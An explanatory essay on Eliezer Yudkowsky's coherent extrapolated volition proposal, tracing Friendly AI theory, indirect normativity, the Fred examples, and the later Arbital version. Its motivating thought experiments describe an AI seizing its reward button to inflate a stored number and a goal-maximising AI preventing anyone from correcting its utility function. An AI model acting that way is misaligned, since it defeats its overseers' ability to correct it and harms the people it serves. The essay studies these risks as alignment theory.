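# Coherent extrapolated volition: the proposal for friendly AI and its distance from a working design

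## What problem was coherent extrapolated volition meant to solve?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act on those wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had helped to found in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

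CEV is one part of a larger project that Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, the attempt to make a very powerful AI whose effects on humanity are reliably good. He did not think CEV was the hardest or most urgent part of that project. His reasons depend on how he expected a superintelligence to behave.

### Why a slightly wrong goal is dangerous

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field of thought. Yudkowsky used a clumsier name, "Really Powerful Optimization Process", to discourage readers from picturing a clever person inside a computer. He meant something that steers the world towards certain outcomes very effectively and need not resemble a person in any other way.

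Where it steers depends on its goal system, the part of an AI that represents its goals and works out what to do about them. The simplest mathematical model of a goal system is a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that rank higher. Suppose an action a leads to an outcome o with probability P(o | a). An AI that maximises expected utility computes, for each action open to it,

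EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and takes the action with the highest result. Greater intelligence makes the probabilities more accurate and lengthens the list of actions that the AI can consider. It does nothing to correct U.

Yudkowsky gave two short examples of what can follow. In one, programmers train an AI to make humans smile, and the AI ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The training examples all show smiling people, but many different rules fit those examples, and "more smile-shaped objects" is one of them. While the AI is weak, pleasing people is the only way it has of producing smiles, so its behaviour looks right. Once it can rearrange matter at a small scale, people become an expensive source. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms and supplies one smile at a time. If a figure of a thousand atoms also satisfies the rule, the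 same matter yields about 7 × 10²⁴ of them. (These numbers are only an illustration, but the gap is so large that the details hardly matter.)

The other example is an AI whose goal is to have a reward button pressed, which users do when the AI pleases them. Button presses track the users' satisfaction only as long as satisfying them is the easiest way to get the button pressed. A sufficiently capable AI could take control of the button, or of the memory that stores the reward total, and then convert the solar system into hardware for storing an ever larger number.

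Both examples are thought experiments about what would follow if an AI had a certain goal, pursued it without limit and had the power to achieve it. A system that pursued its goal only weakly, or that people could still correct, would do less damage with the same mistaken goal. The argument is therefore strongest for the machine Yudkowsky had in mind, one that improves its own design until nobody can stop it.

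A superintelligence would very likely know that nobody wanted a solar system full of smiley faces. That knowledge would enter its calculation through the probabilities, but the AI would have no reason to act on it unless U already gave weight to what people want. Yudkowsky had made a related mistake himself. By his own account, a philosophical blunder about how morality works led him to believe at sixteen that he only needed to create a powerful self-improving process and let it go. He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty.

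### Friendly AI before CEV

Yudkowsky first treated the subject at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), three years before the CEV essay. He defined a Friendly AI as one that can make real-world plans and takes actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, and that continues to do so however far it advances. He ruled out any solution that works only because the AI has limited intelligence or holds false beliefs, since such a solution would fail in the long run. To be cautious, he also assumed that people cannot restrain an AI by force, so safety would depend mostly on the AI's own goals.

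Yudkowsky's usual summary of what a friendly AI would do included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he immediately added that he meant the phrase for fellow humans, not for an AI. He spent most of his effort on how an AI could recover from its makers' mistakes about what it should do. He described a "perfectly Friendly" AI as one that does the right thing even if one programmer has misunderstood what that is, and a "truly perfect" AI as one that does so even if all of them have. If a later researcher wrote a better book on a completely different philosophical basis, the truly perfect AI would redesign itself to match that book.

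Yudkowsky illustrated part of the reasoning with an invented planet where people fight bitterly in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. A faction called the Dexters wants the right, and one called the Sinisters wants the left. Both want fewer accidents because they value human life, but they disagree about which side is safer, which can be tested. A friendly traffic controller doesn't need to be told which side to choose. It can aim for fewer accidents, find out which side is safer and direct the cars there. Yudkowsky admitted that the example is tidier than real politics, as he could not think of an interesting real issue that people argue in purely practical terms. Still, it shows the central idea of CEV, which is to look past what people currently demand to what they would ask for if they had the facts.

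Yudkowsky later said the technical aim of this early work was to find a utility function that people could correct, and that would stay correctable while the AI rewrote its own code. An AI that maximises a fixed utility function will prevent anyone from changing it, because a changed function would lead to outcomes that score worse by the present one. By 2004 he thought he had come "not even close" to getting the theory right, though he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in it. He also said he had concentrated on structure to avoid the question of content, and CEV was his attempt to say what a friendly AI should ultimately try to bring about.

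### The three problems

At the start of the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky divided the work of Friendly AI into three problems. He used "abstract invariant" to mean whatever part of an AI's goals stays the same while the AI changes everything else about itself.

1. Keeping a well-specified goal stable in an AI that modifies itself. An AI that improves by rewriting its own code could alter its goal by accident at any rewrite. Yudkowsky called this problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".
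2. Choosing something good to do with the AI. He placed this about midway in theoretical difficulty.
3. Designing a framework for the goal that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He called this the hard part, and the smiley faces and the reward button are his examples of it.

The wording of the hard part is loose, but a passage just below it, in which Yudkowsky listed ways a project could destroy humanity, makes the meaning clearer. A team might find a few techniques that work, without understanding why, and combine them into a system that improves itself. It might use a process such as directed evolution, which does not keep any goal stable. Or it might learn how to preserve a goal through every rewrite with near certainty, but lack the understanding "to choose an invariant that does what the programmer thinks it does". In the third case, solving the stability problem makes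 matters worse because it makes a mistaken goal permanent. The hard part, then, is giving the machine the goal its designers meant to give it. The last item on his list was brute force. Growing computing power lowers the skill a project needs to build something dangerous, but in his view it does not help anyone build something friendly.

Yudkowsky gave no argument for the ranking beyond these examples. They show that a machine can end up with a different goal from the one its designer intended, but not that choosing a good goal is easier than transferring it, or that stability is easier than either. The ranking is best read as one researcher's judgement in 2004 about problems that nobody had solved.

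CEV belongs to the second problem, though Yudkowsky did not put it exactly that way. He introduced the essay as an update to the part of the theory that describes the objective. Near the end, he said it set out what he wanted at the time, not how to achieve it. He added that the technical work was hard, required actual mathematics and was not in the essay. He compared describing the objective to explaining why you want to fly to London, and describing the rest of the theory to explaining a Boeing 747.

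Yudkowsky published the easy half of the work partly because he felt a duty to tell people what he intended to do if he succeeded with the rest. He also thought that a project could fail as completely at its last step as at its first, and observed that most revolutions that win power then go wrong over what to do with it. Even so, he feared that the essay would be a distraction, since people enjoy arguing about morality and can do so without any technical knowledge. Members of his mailing list who wanted to speculate about what CEV would decide therefore had to donate to the Institute first, at ten dollars for 48 hours.

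### Indirect normativity

It is hard to give an AI a good goal by deciding what is good and writing it down, because the goal must ultimately be defined in operations that a computer can carry out. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considered a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function that ranks outcomes by how much happiness they contain, but no programming language has a primitive term for happiness. Defining it as pleasure or fulfilment only postpones the difficulty, because those words need definitions too. Bostrom noted that justice, freedom or human rights would raise similar issues.

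Even if the programmer managed to define happiness precisely, the definition might be wrong, or happiness might not be the only thing worth having, and a superintelligence would then pursue the error with great competence. Bostrom calls the alternative indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the extrapolation of human volition as an example and notes that the approach leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI. The programmers write a precise question whose answer they don't know, such as what people would want after learning the relevant facts, and tell the AI to act on the answer, whereas in the direct method they write "maximise happiness" in some precise form.

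The case for handing over that work rests on what Bostrom called the principle of epistemic deference. As the EA Forum summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading guide, includes a dissent from a writer who would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considers moral questions for itself. Such an AI might conclude that it ought to replace humanity with a worthier species, and the writer thinks people would be entitled to resist even if the conclusion were correct.

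The objection is strongest against an AI instructed to find out what is morally right and do it. Under CEV, the AI would investigate the narrower question of what humans would want, so it could not replace humanity on the basis of a moral theory that the extrapolated humans would reject. It could still reach conclusions that shock people today, so the objection still has some force.

Indirect normativity still requires definitions. A programmer who avoids defining happiness must instead define what a person is, what it means for that person to know more, and which changes to their thinking count as improvements. The approach has some advantage, since one procedure might correct many errors that a fixed list would preserve. But the programmer still has to get the procedure into the machine intact, which is the third of Yudkowsky's problems.

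### Target, method and machine

Researchers now use the term "alignment target" for what an AI should aim at, as distinct from the method that makes it aim there. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an alignment target. Yudkowsky's reference page on the forum LessWrong, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes CEV as what to do with an extremely advanced AI if you are extremely confident that you can align it on complicated targets. He did not intend it for anyone's first AI.

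That confidence would have to come from a method, and Bostrom identified a timing problem that any method would face. As *Superintelligence 20* quotes him, an unintelligent AI may be unable to understand or even represent a humanly meaningful value, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist attempts to change its existing values. The programmers must install the target between those two points, or install something early on that will develop into it. Defining the target more exactly, or choosing a better one, does not tell them how to install it.

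Yudkowsky lists what building the system would take in one sentence of the 2004 essay: funding, people, working theories of both AI and Friendly AI, and a period of teaching the system. The builders would have to finish all of this before anyone else built a machine that merely improves itself.

Saying what an AI should aim at, knowing how to make it aim there and being able to build it are three separate achievements, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other two. Yudkowsky mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect human life and prevent distress exactly as designed, and give no weight to liberty. Their maker had a working machine and a reliable method but chose a bad target. The builders of the smiley-face AI can make a powerful machine but have no method for aiming it, so their good intentions make no difference. A group with an excellent target and a sound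 method on paper may still have no AI, and a less careful group may finish first.

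## What does coherent extrapolated volition propose, step by step?

Yudkowsky (2004) announced the essay in *Update to Friendly AI theory* under its first title, *Collective Volition*. The essay's procedure starts with one person who has made a simple mistake. Yudkowsky then adds further ways to improve that person's judgement, a way to combine the volitions of billions of people, and a way for the result to replace the procedure that produced it.

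### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's "decision" and used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

There are several ways to describe what went wrong. Fred will be disappointed, and he will predictably wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the diamond, and named box A only because he guessed it was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for box B. These descriptions agree here, but a drug that made Fred content with an empty box would remove his disappointment and regret without giving him what he would have chosen. CEV relies mainly on what Fred would have chosen, with predictable regret as supporting evidence.

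Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle what to do about it. The helper could advise him to ask for the other box, let him look inside both, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he is more careful next time.

The step from "Fred asked for A" to "Fred wants B" is so short that people take it without noticing. Yudkowsky then posed a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and must decide what the code of a friendly AI should look like. He would need to learn many facts and skills, and to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Even a successful crash course would take years, and small accidents along the way would produce different Freds who wrote different code. Today's Fred might not recognise any of these later Freds. Still, some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want anyone to build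 an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what either of those things is.

Yudkowsky used the word "dynamic" for the procedure that gets from Fred to Fred's volition. It takes information about Fred's mind and whatever else the AI knows, does what the essay calls "something complicated", and returns an estimate of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky pointed out that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" does not make it one, since someone could give that name to a program that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and interprets the waving of its leaves. He thought it hopeless to write the procedure as an ordinary program, and expected to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

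When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described an ideal version in which one would take a detailed model of someone's mind, insert new knowledge, give the person a year to think, let them grow up for another fifty years, and see what they believe at the end. The AI would only have to estimate the result without running the experiment, as an engineer can estimate whether a bridge would hold without loading it until it breaks. Yudkowsky wanted a question with a factual answer, so that a more intelligent AI would answer it more accurately.

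### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three quantities to track the different ways an estimate of what somebody would want can be unreliable. He called the quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is the degree to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can compute whether you will, your volition about bananas has some spread. Muddle is the degree to which a wish contradicts itself. Your wish is muddled if you would refuse the banana when offered it but complain if you didn't get it.

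Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to you, but only after long education and argument. At a long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible rather than merely annoying or outrageous. Your actual decision is at distance zero. Distance and spread often increase together, as they do during Fred's crash course, but they don't have to. For example, an AI might predict with near certainty that Fred would come to hold an opinion that makes no sense to him today.

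Yudkowsky thought that people who help each other should not extrapolate far from what the other person currently wants. Humans extrapolate badly and are too eager to run other people's lives, so nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. He considered parents and children a dangerous exception. He did not apply the same limit to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that explains why a wish would be fatal, and then grants it because Fred insists, is hardly better than a murderer. Treating the AI differently makes sense only if its builders succeed in making it extrapolate better than people do, without the human urge to meddle.

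### Improving one person's judgement

The definition begins with what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ...".

"Knew more" is the diamond case. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, had already defended a rough formula for it. Let U(x) be the value Fred places on an outcome x, P(x | a) the probability he gives that outcome if he takes action a, and F(x | a) its true frequency. Then

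- Fred's decision is the action with the highest Σ U(x) × P(x | a);
- Fred's volition is the action with the highest Σ U(x) × F(x | a).

Suppose Fred values the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, and is 80% sure the diamond is in box A. Box A then scores 0.8 and box B scores 0.2. The diamond is actually in box B, so correcting his beliefs changes the scores to 0 for A and 1 for B, while his values stay the same.

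Wei Dai, who was arguing with Yudkowsky on a mailing list, objected that nobody can separate values from beliefs so neatly, because for any pair of values and beliefs there are infinitely many other pairs that would produce the same choices in every situation. For example, a man who dislikes diamonds, values one at −1, and is 80% sure that it is in box B would pick box A, as Fred does, because box A scores −0.2 for him and box B scores −0.8. Once both men learn that the diamond is in box B, Fred switches to B and the other man stays with A. Their volitions were opposite even though they had made the same choice. One more question would tell these two men apart, but Dai claimed that some pairs of people could never be told apart by any choice.

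Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to look inside people's heads as well as studying their choices. He hoped to find out what produced the choices and which parts behaved like values and which like beliefs, though he expected the two to overlap. He admitted that he had not looked into Dai's result and was reasoning intuitively. If his reply works, even the simplest clause of CEV requires detailed knowledge of how a person's mind works as well as a record of what they have done.

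More knowledge does not always give a clear answer. In another version of the example, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond could be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky called Fred's volition in this case muddled.

Yudkowsky illustrated "thought faster" with a person who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simple method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. They may have had all the relevant facts from the start. Yudkowsky stretched the phrase to include thinking better, for example with more neurons, and warned that the harder you would find the result to understand, the greater its distance.

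A darker story illustrates "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, which he currently imagines doing by becoming a celestial being of pure energy. The AI predicts that this hope will deepen over the years, even after Fred learns that such beings are a myth. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore left the killing out of Fred's volition, and called this a medium-distance extrapolation.

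This clause goes beyond correcting mistakes by giving some of Fred's desires authority over others. The AI applies a standard that Fred already holds, rather than an outside rule against hatred. The clause therefore has no built-in bias towards kindness. If Fred wished he were more ruthless, the same step could take him in that direction. Yudkowsky hoped that most people's wishes to be different point towards what he called the "humane", meaning what we wish we were rather than what we are. He described his confidence in this as intuition and "worthless reasoning".

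Extrapolating a person's wish to be better can make their other wishes easier or harder to predict. Someone who can't decide whether to move to Detroit or Salt Lake City might reliably choose Australia if they were a nicer person. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may also be unsure about hundreds of other decisions that depend on it.

Finally, the AI has to predict what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, and some of that influence makes them kinder, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict how they would interact, rather than what each person would become after making every decision alone. It may leave out influences that people would not want it to follow, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He thought that predicting either one person or a society in detail was probably intractable,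 although predicting a society sounds much harder. He expected the AI to predict some general features of the result with confidence and to record the rest as spread.

### Combining billions of wishes

When predictions diverge because they depend on decisions humanity has not made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait for people to choose. This is what "converges rather than diverges" means in the clause about extrapolation.

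The clause about wishes that "cohere rather than interfere" concerns disagreement between people. Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement, without strong disagreement, among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point in question. Coherence increases when more people agree, when they feel more strongly and when their views are more settled. Opposition reduces it, though muddled opposition reduces it less. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

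He gave no formula, so the calculation below is only an illustration. For each side, it multiplies the percentage of people by the strength and the clarity of their wish, each measured from 0 to 1.

| Group | Share of people (%) | Strength | Clarity | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority in favour | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Minority against | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The minority wins by 9 to 6. Only the 60 and the 10 come from Yudkowsky. The values for strength and clarity, their scales and the decision to multiply are invented, and changing them can change the winner. With a clarity of 0.8, the majority would score 9.6 and win. It would also win, by about 13.4 to 9.5, if the formula used the square root of strength, so that intense feelings counted for less. A working system would have to settle these matters, including how to compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's.

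Coherence determines how much the AI may do on humanity's behalf. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because ruling out one narrow kind of future leaves nearly all the others available, while steering humanity into one narrow future closes off nearly all the rest. Spread, muddle and distance should also weaken a positive instruction faster than they weaken a warning.

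In his example, there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. In the invented units above, a wish that starts with a score of 9 might keep half its score as a warning (4.5) and a tenth as an instruction (0.9). If the AI needed a score of at least 3 to act, it would protect the cheesecakes but leave people's diets alone.

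The procedure does not force people to agree. The LessWrong wiki's entry on CEV includes Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, not that those wishes will turn out to be coherent. If the wishes of humanity as a whole are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky wanted such a failure to be visible and safe.

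Yudkowsky allowed the AI a little searching before it gave up. It could extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without conflicting with long-distance vetoes. If that failed, it could try the steps in one other order. If that failed too, it should conclude that humanity doesn't seem to want anything in the relevant sense. The search had to stay small and accept an adequate answer instead of looking for the most coherent one. This is because, with enough definitions of "want", there is likely to be one on which people appear to agree, whether or not it has much to do with what they want. He also wanted a person to check that the answer made sense.

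### A procedure that can replace itself

The last two clauses apply the method to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that before the AI works out what Fred's volition would decide, it must work out which of his desires he would want included. Yudkowsky used "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", a label he admitted was arbitrary, for the system's ability to rewrite or replace its own procedure.

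This looks circular, because the AI seems to need the improved procedure in order to find it. Yudkowsky avoided the circle by taking the steps in order. You first ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. You then ask what that wiser version of you would choose, and continue until the answer stops changing, keeping track of the growing distance. This requires a usable first step. An invented word such as "flongy" doesn't provide one, because asking how you would define it if you were flongier gives you nowhere to start. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each of them best by its own standard.

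The first step is what Yudkowsky called the initial dynamic, which is meant to answer a question such as what procedure for extrapolating volition we would want or, more generally, what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be a better version of CEV, a legislature, a constitution or something that isn't an AI at all. The procedure the programmers write must be exact enough to run and good enough to answer extremely difficult questions, but it doesn't have to be the best one. Yudkowsky expected them to adjust it for years before it began rewriting itself.

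In the June mailing-list reply *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he wanted the AI to treat its own decisions, including those about its own code, as approximations to what extrapolated humanity would decide. He rejected giving the AI a fixed goal of satisfying human desires, because it could achieve that goal by altering people so that they were easy to satisfy. He chose "decide" over "want" because people do not maximise expected utility, and some of their decisions are about how to make decisions, such as whether to look for the best option or settle for a good one.

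According to the LessWrong entry, the initial dynamic would generate the AI's utility function. This version is easier to imagine, but it leaves out the possibility that extrapolated humanity would not choose a utility function at all. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to define his own version formally.

### The change of mind after two days

At the start of the essay, Yudkowsky predicted that it would stay current until late June. Two days later, he realised that he had been confusing CEV as a way of asking what future people want with CEV as a system that people would live under, which he called a "Nice Place to Live".

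He suggested that people live in a world with a small set of background rules they could learn and understand, which would work like facts of nature rather than laws. One current rule is that people age, weaken and die, and he would have preferred the opposite. But he did not want to put such suggestions into the initial dynamic, because they were guesses, they made the system more complicated, and some would be hard to remove once in place. If people wanted them, a decent initial dynamic should be able to find that out.

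The same reasoning changed the status of the rules about coherence and influence. Making changes easy to block is an attractive caution in a world that people have to live in, but it also protects the programmers' mistakes. Suppose that most of extrapolated humanity clearly wants a different procedure, and a minority strongly prefers the first one. Rules that require compromise might force the two sides to adopt something in between, and then to compromise again over whether to stop compromising. Yudkowsky decided that a side that wins strongly enough should be able to replace the initial dynamic outright. The earlier rules might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not obstruct its replacement.

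He did not say how strong the win would have to be. The decision is also awkward because it removes some of the protection against replacing the whole procedure too easily, which is the most consequential thing the system could do. The remaining protection has to be weak enough to let the system correct the programmers' errors, but strong enough to stop an error in the extrapolation from rewriting everything else.

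In this episode, Yudkowsky changed his mind about which rules belong in the starting procedure. He kept the main idea of CEV and defended it again later, though some readers have concluded that he gave it up almost as soon as he published it. He did write that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005, and he left the older passages in the essay to show that he was still working on it.

### Emergency first aid

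Despite its scope, CEV might not do very much. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to apply "emergency first aid to human civilization", but not to do humanity's work or decide its future. He imagined that it would give people time to grow up. As their decisions came closer to their volitions, their direct votes would come to determine what the system did.

The AI would need less accuracy for a limited aim, such as deciding whether to prevent an obvious catastrophe, because it would not have to predict what each person would think after fifty years of reflection. Yudkowsky thought it could be enough to act on if, for example, the AI were 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people in agreement. He expected agreement to be more likely where the need was more obvious.

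He also did not want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning. He feared that they would ask it for answers instead of working out their own philosophies. He thought the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority, and people who disagreed would have no duty to change their minds.

However, first aid is only a prediction about what people would choose. The initial dynamic would not hold the AI to it if extrapolated humanity clearly wanted something much more drastic. Yudkowsky acknowledged that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things if the extrapolation went wrong.

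### The later version

Yudkowsky restated the proposal on a reference page for Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He replaced the diamond example with one in which a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would ask for it if they knew what you know. He also wrote "want*" for what people would want after extrapolation, to distinguish it from what they want now.

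The new summary states the clauses about the individual more neatly. People would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. Self-knowledge now mostly covers the wish to be a better person. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes might believe he acts out of goodness, then change his mind when he sees how bitter he feels towards the people who wear them. Self-control is less straightforward because someone has to say which part of a person should control the others, and Yudkowsky noted that this question remains open. The new summary omits the phrase about growing up together. He may still have intended it, but a reader who has only the later version could easily imagine billions of people each reaching their conclusions alone.

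In Yudkowsky's later account, nearly everybody's extrapolated volition might oppose being turned into paperclips without agreeing on the best pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not intervene in the second. In 2004, he treated "humanity wants nothing coherent" as a possible answer. He later regarded it as a sign that the programmers had probably chosen a silly definition of volition, since there must be some way to help a large group of people, if only by feeding the hungry ones.

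He applied the same test to muddle. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, because onions would need a higher value than themselves. There are still sensible ways to help. You could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks, or work out which they would enjoy most. You could let them choose for themselves and focus on making sure that nobody has poisoned the pizza. You could also work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular, provided the answer did not depend too much on how you explained it. These methods can lead to different toppings, so the programmers would still have to choose between them or find a way to ask.

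Yudkowsky now used a model by Bostrom to explain how a minority could outweigh a majority. In the model, delegates have limited influence and can use most of it on the issues they care about most. In 2023 he added a warning that one version of this bargaining would give far too much power to people who want others to suffer.

Yudkowsky also added a check on the outcome. In 2004 he had accepted that a selfish majority might prevail and thought it dangerous to adjust the procedure in advance to prevent that, though he would have let the programmers stop and try again a few times. In the later version, the AI first extrapolates the volition of everyone alive. It then extrapolates the volition of only the project's contributors, which may approve or reject the first result but not edit it. If it rejects the result, the AI repeats the calculation for everyone, leaving out any part of a person's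 extrapolated decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volition then approves or rejects the new result, and if it rejects this one too, the AI shuts down.

The largest change is when to use CEV. In 2004, Yudkowsky planned it for the Singularity Institute's own superintelligence. He later ruled it out for a first AI, partly because its goal is open-ended. If general AI was twenty years away or less, he thought it wiser to begin with a Task AGI, a general AI limited to a bounded task set by its operators. They would use it for something relatively simple that would remove the immediate danger. People could agree beforehand to attempt CEV next.

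## Why ask what everyone would want instead of writing down good values?

Yudkowsky's later plan requires people to agree on CEV before anyone can run it, so they need a reason to choose it over a list of good values. By his account, most people who thought about AI morality in 2004 wanted such a list. He believed that using one would be a mistake even if the people who wrote it knew how to install it in an AI.

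### What a short list leaves out

Yudkowsky called these proposals the "Four Great Moral Principles" or the "Ten Commandments". A human student interprets a moral principle using hundreds of feelings and assumptions already shared with the teacher, but an AI would have only the words.

He then supposed that the programmers could transfer part of human psychology as well. Let human values be a sum with one component for each drive:

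U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x).

The number 245 stands for "hundreds", and he acknowledged that people don't really run on utility functions. The programmers copy the first ten components, with some errors, as V₁ to V₁₀, and the AI maximises the sum of those ten. Suppose V₁ is safety from injury, U₁₁ is liberty, and locking everyone indoors would add 1 to safety and subtract 500 from liberty. The full sum would fall by 499, but the AI's sum would rise by 1, so it would lock the doors. It would do the same if liberty fell by a million, because its sum doesn't include liberty.

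A longer list would help, but it is hard to know when to stop. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher William Frankena, whose list of things worth having for their own sake begins with life, consciousness and activity and continues for dozens of items. Yudkowsky thinks it is still incomplete, and that only an analysis of human minds could complete it. He gives a similar answer to people who want the AI to promote liberal democratic values. He says that those values are good but so are other things, and that anyone who wrote down a definition of them would probably want to adjust it after further discussion.

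Some people believe that one moral principle should override everything else. Yudkowsky replied that if the argument for it would convince anyone who listened with an open mind, it would also convince extrapolated humanity, which would then put the principle into effect. This won't satisfy someone who thinks torture would be wrong even if every human came to approve of it.

The argument from omission is strong against giving a short list of values to an AI that pursues them without limit and that nobody can correct, but much weaker against a list of prohibitions for a machine with a narrow task. The people writing a list could also add a rule for amending it, but they would then have to say who may amend it and on what grounds, which is close to the question CEV is meant to answer.

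### The ancient Greeks

A complete list of values could still be wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that if the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence, they would have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle, and everyone born since would have had to live with the result. Modern programmers may be making mistakes just as serious. In 2004, he pointed out that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory, and wondered which present customs would horrify later generations. His candidates included sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. He complained that no other proposal for AI morality he had seen included a way out if its principles were mistaken.

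To solve this, the Greeks needed a test for moral progress that they could state without knowing where progress would lead. Yudkowsky proposes counting a change as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Letting the AI's values drift would not have worked, since values can get worse. Nor could the Greeks have told the AI to predict what people would believe in a thousand years and adopt that, because its own actions would affect those beliefs, and by then people might have damaged their minds while trying to modify their brains.

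A Greek who had noticed that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons could have accepted this test. If he admired death in battle because of false beliefs about the gods or the enemy, learning the facts might have changed his mind, but he might have gone on admiring it if he valued it for its own sake. A fixed list of values would have preserved the error, whereas extrapolation offers only a chance of correcting it.

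### Agreeing on a question before anyone knows the answer

Yudkowsky also argues that people can agree on a procedure even when they disagree about what it will find. He imagines two physicists, Millikan and Nannikan. Millikan correctly thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, while Nannikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants to program an AI with the other's figure or with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, which would be a thousand times too small. But they could agree to build an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability and favours simpler explanations, because each expects it to confirm his own figure. Agreement would be easier before the AI had produced an answer.

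The comparison with ethics is imperfect because two people's extrapolated wishes might simply differ, as Yudkowsky concedes, whereas an electron's mass doesn't depend on what either physicist thinks. Someone whose extrapolated wishes lose to other people's may therefore not have been wrong about anything, as Nannikan would be if the AI found against him. Still, before the results are known, Alice can't give Carol a good reason why the AI should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, unless Carol expects her own to be closer to Alice's. Yudkowsky therefore regards extrapolating everyone as the obvious Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out, even if they can't negotiate.

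In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky tested the idea against values he found repellent. Readers sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His first answer was that they would fail like other careless programmers and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagined a team with al-Qaeda's morals but enough skill to succeed, and enough caution to fear that their own mistakes might ruin the future of Islam.

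These programmers ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. They could tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he wouldn't listen. They need advice that he could accept and that might correct even his deepest errors. The best they can do is tell him not to trust his present self, and to work from what he would think if he knew more and had grown up further with the rest of humanity. They would prefer that he extrapolate only what Muslims would want, but he would never agree, so they ask him to include everyone. They then realise that they should follow this advice too. Yudkowsky said he asked himself what advice he would give such programmers, and then followed it himself.

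The programmers in Yudkowsky's argument agree because he assumes they have the self-doubt that CEV appeals to. He excluded everyone who simply wanted to take over the world. He admitted that he didn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and he knew of at most one real project cautious enough to qualify.

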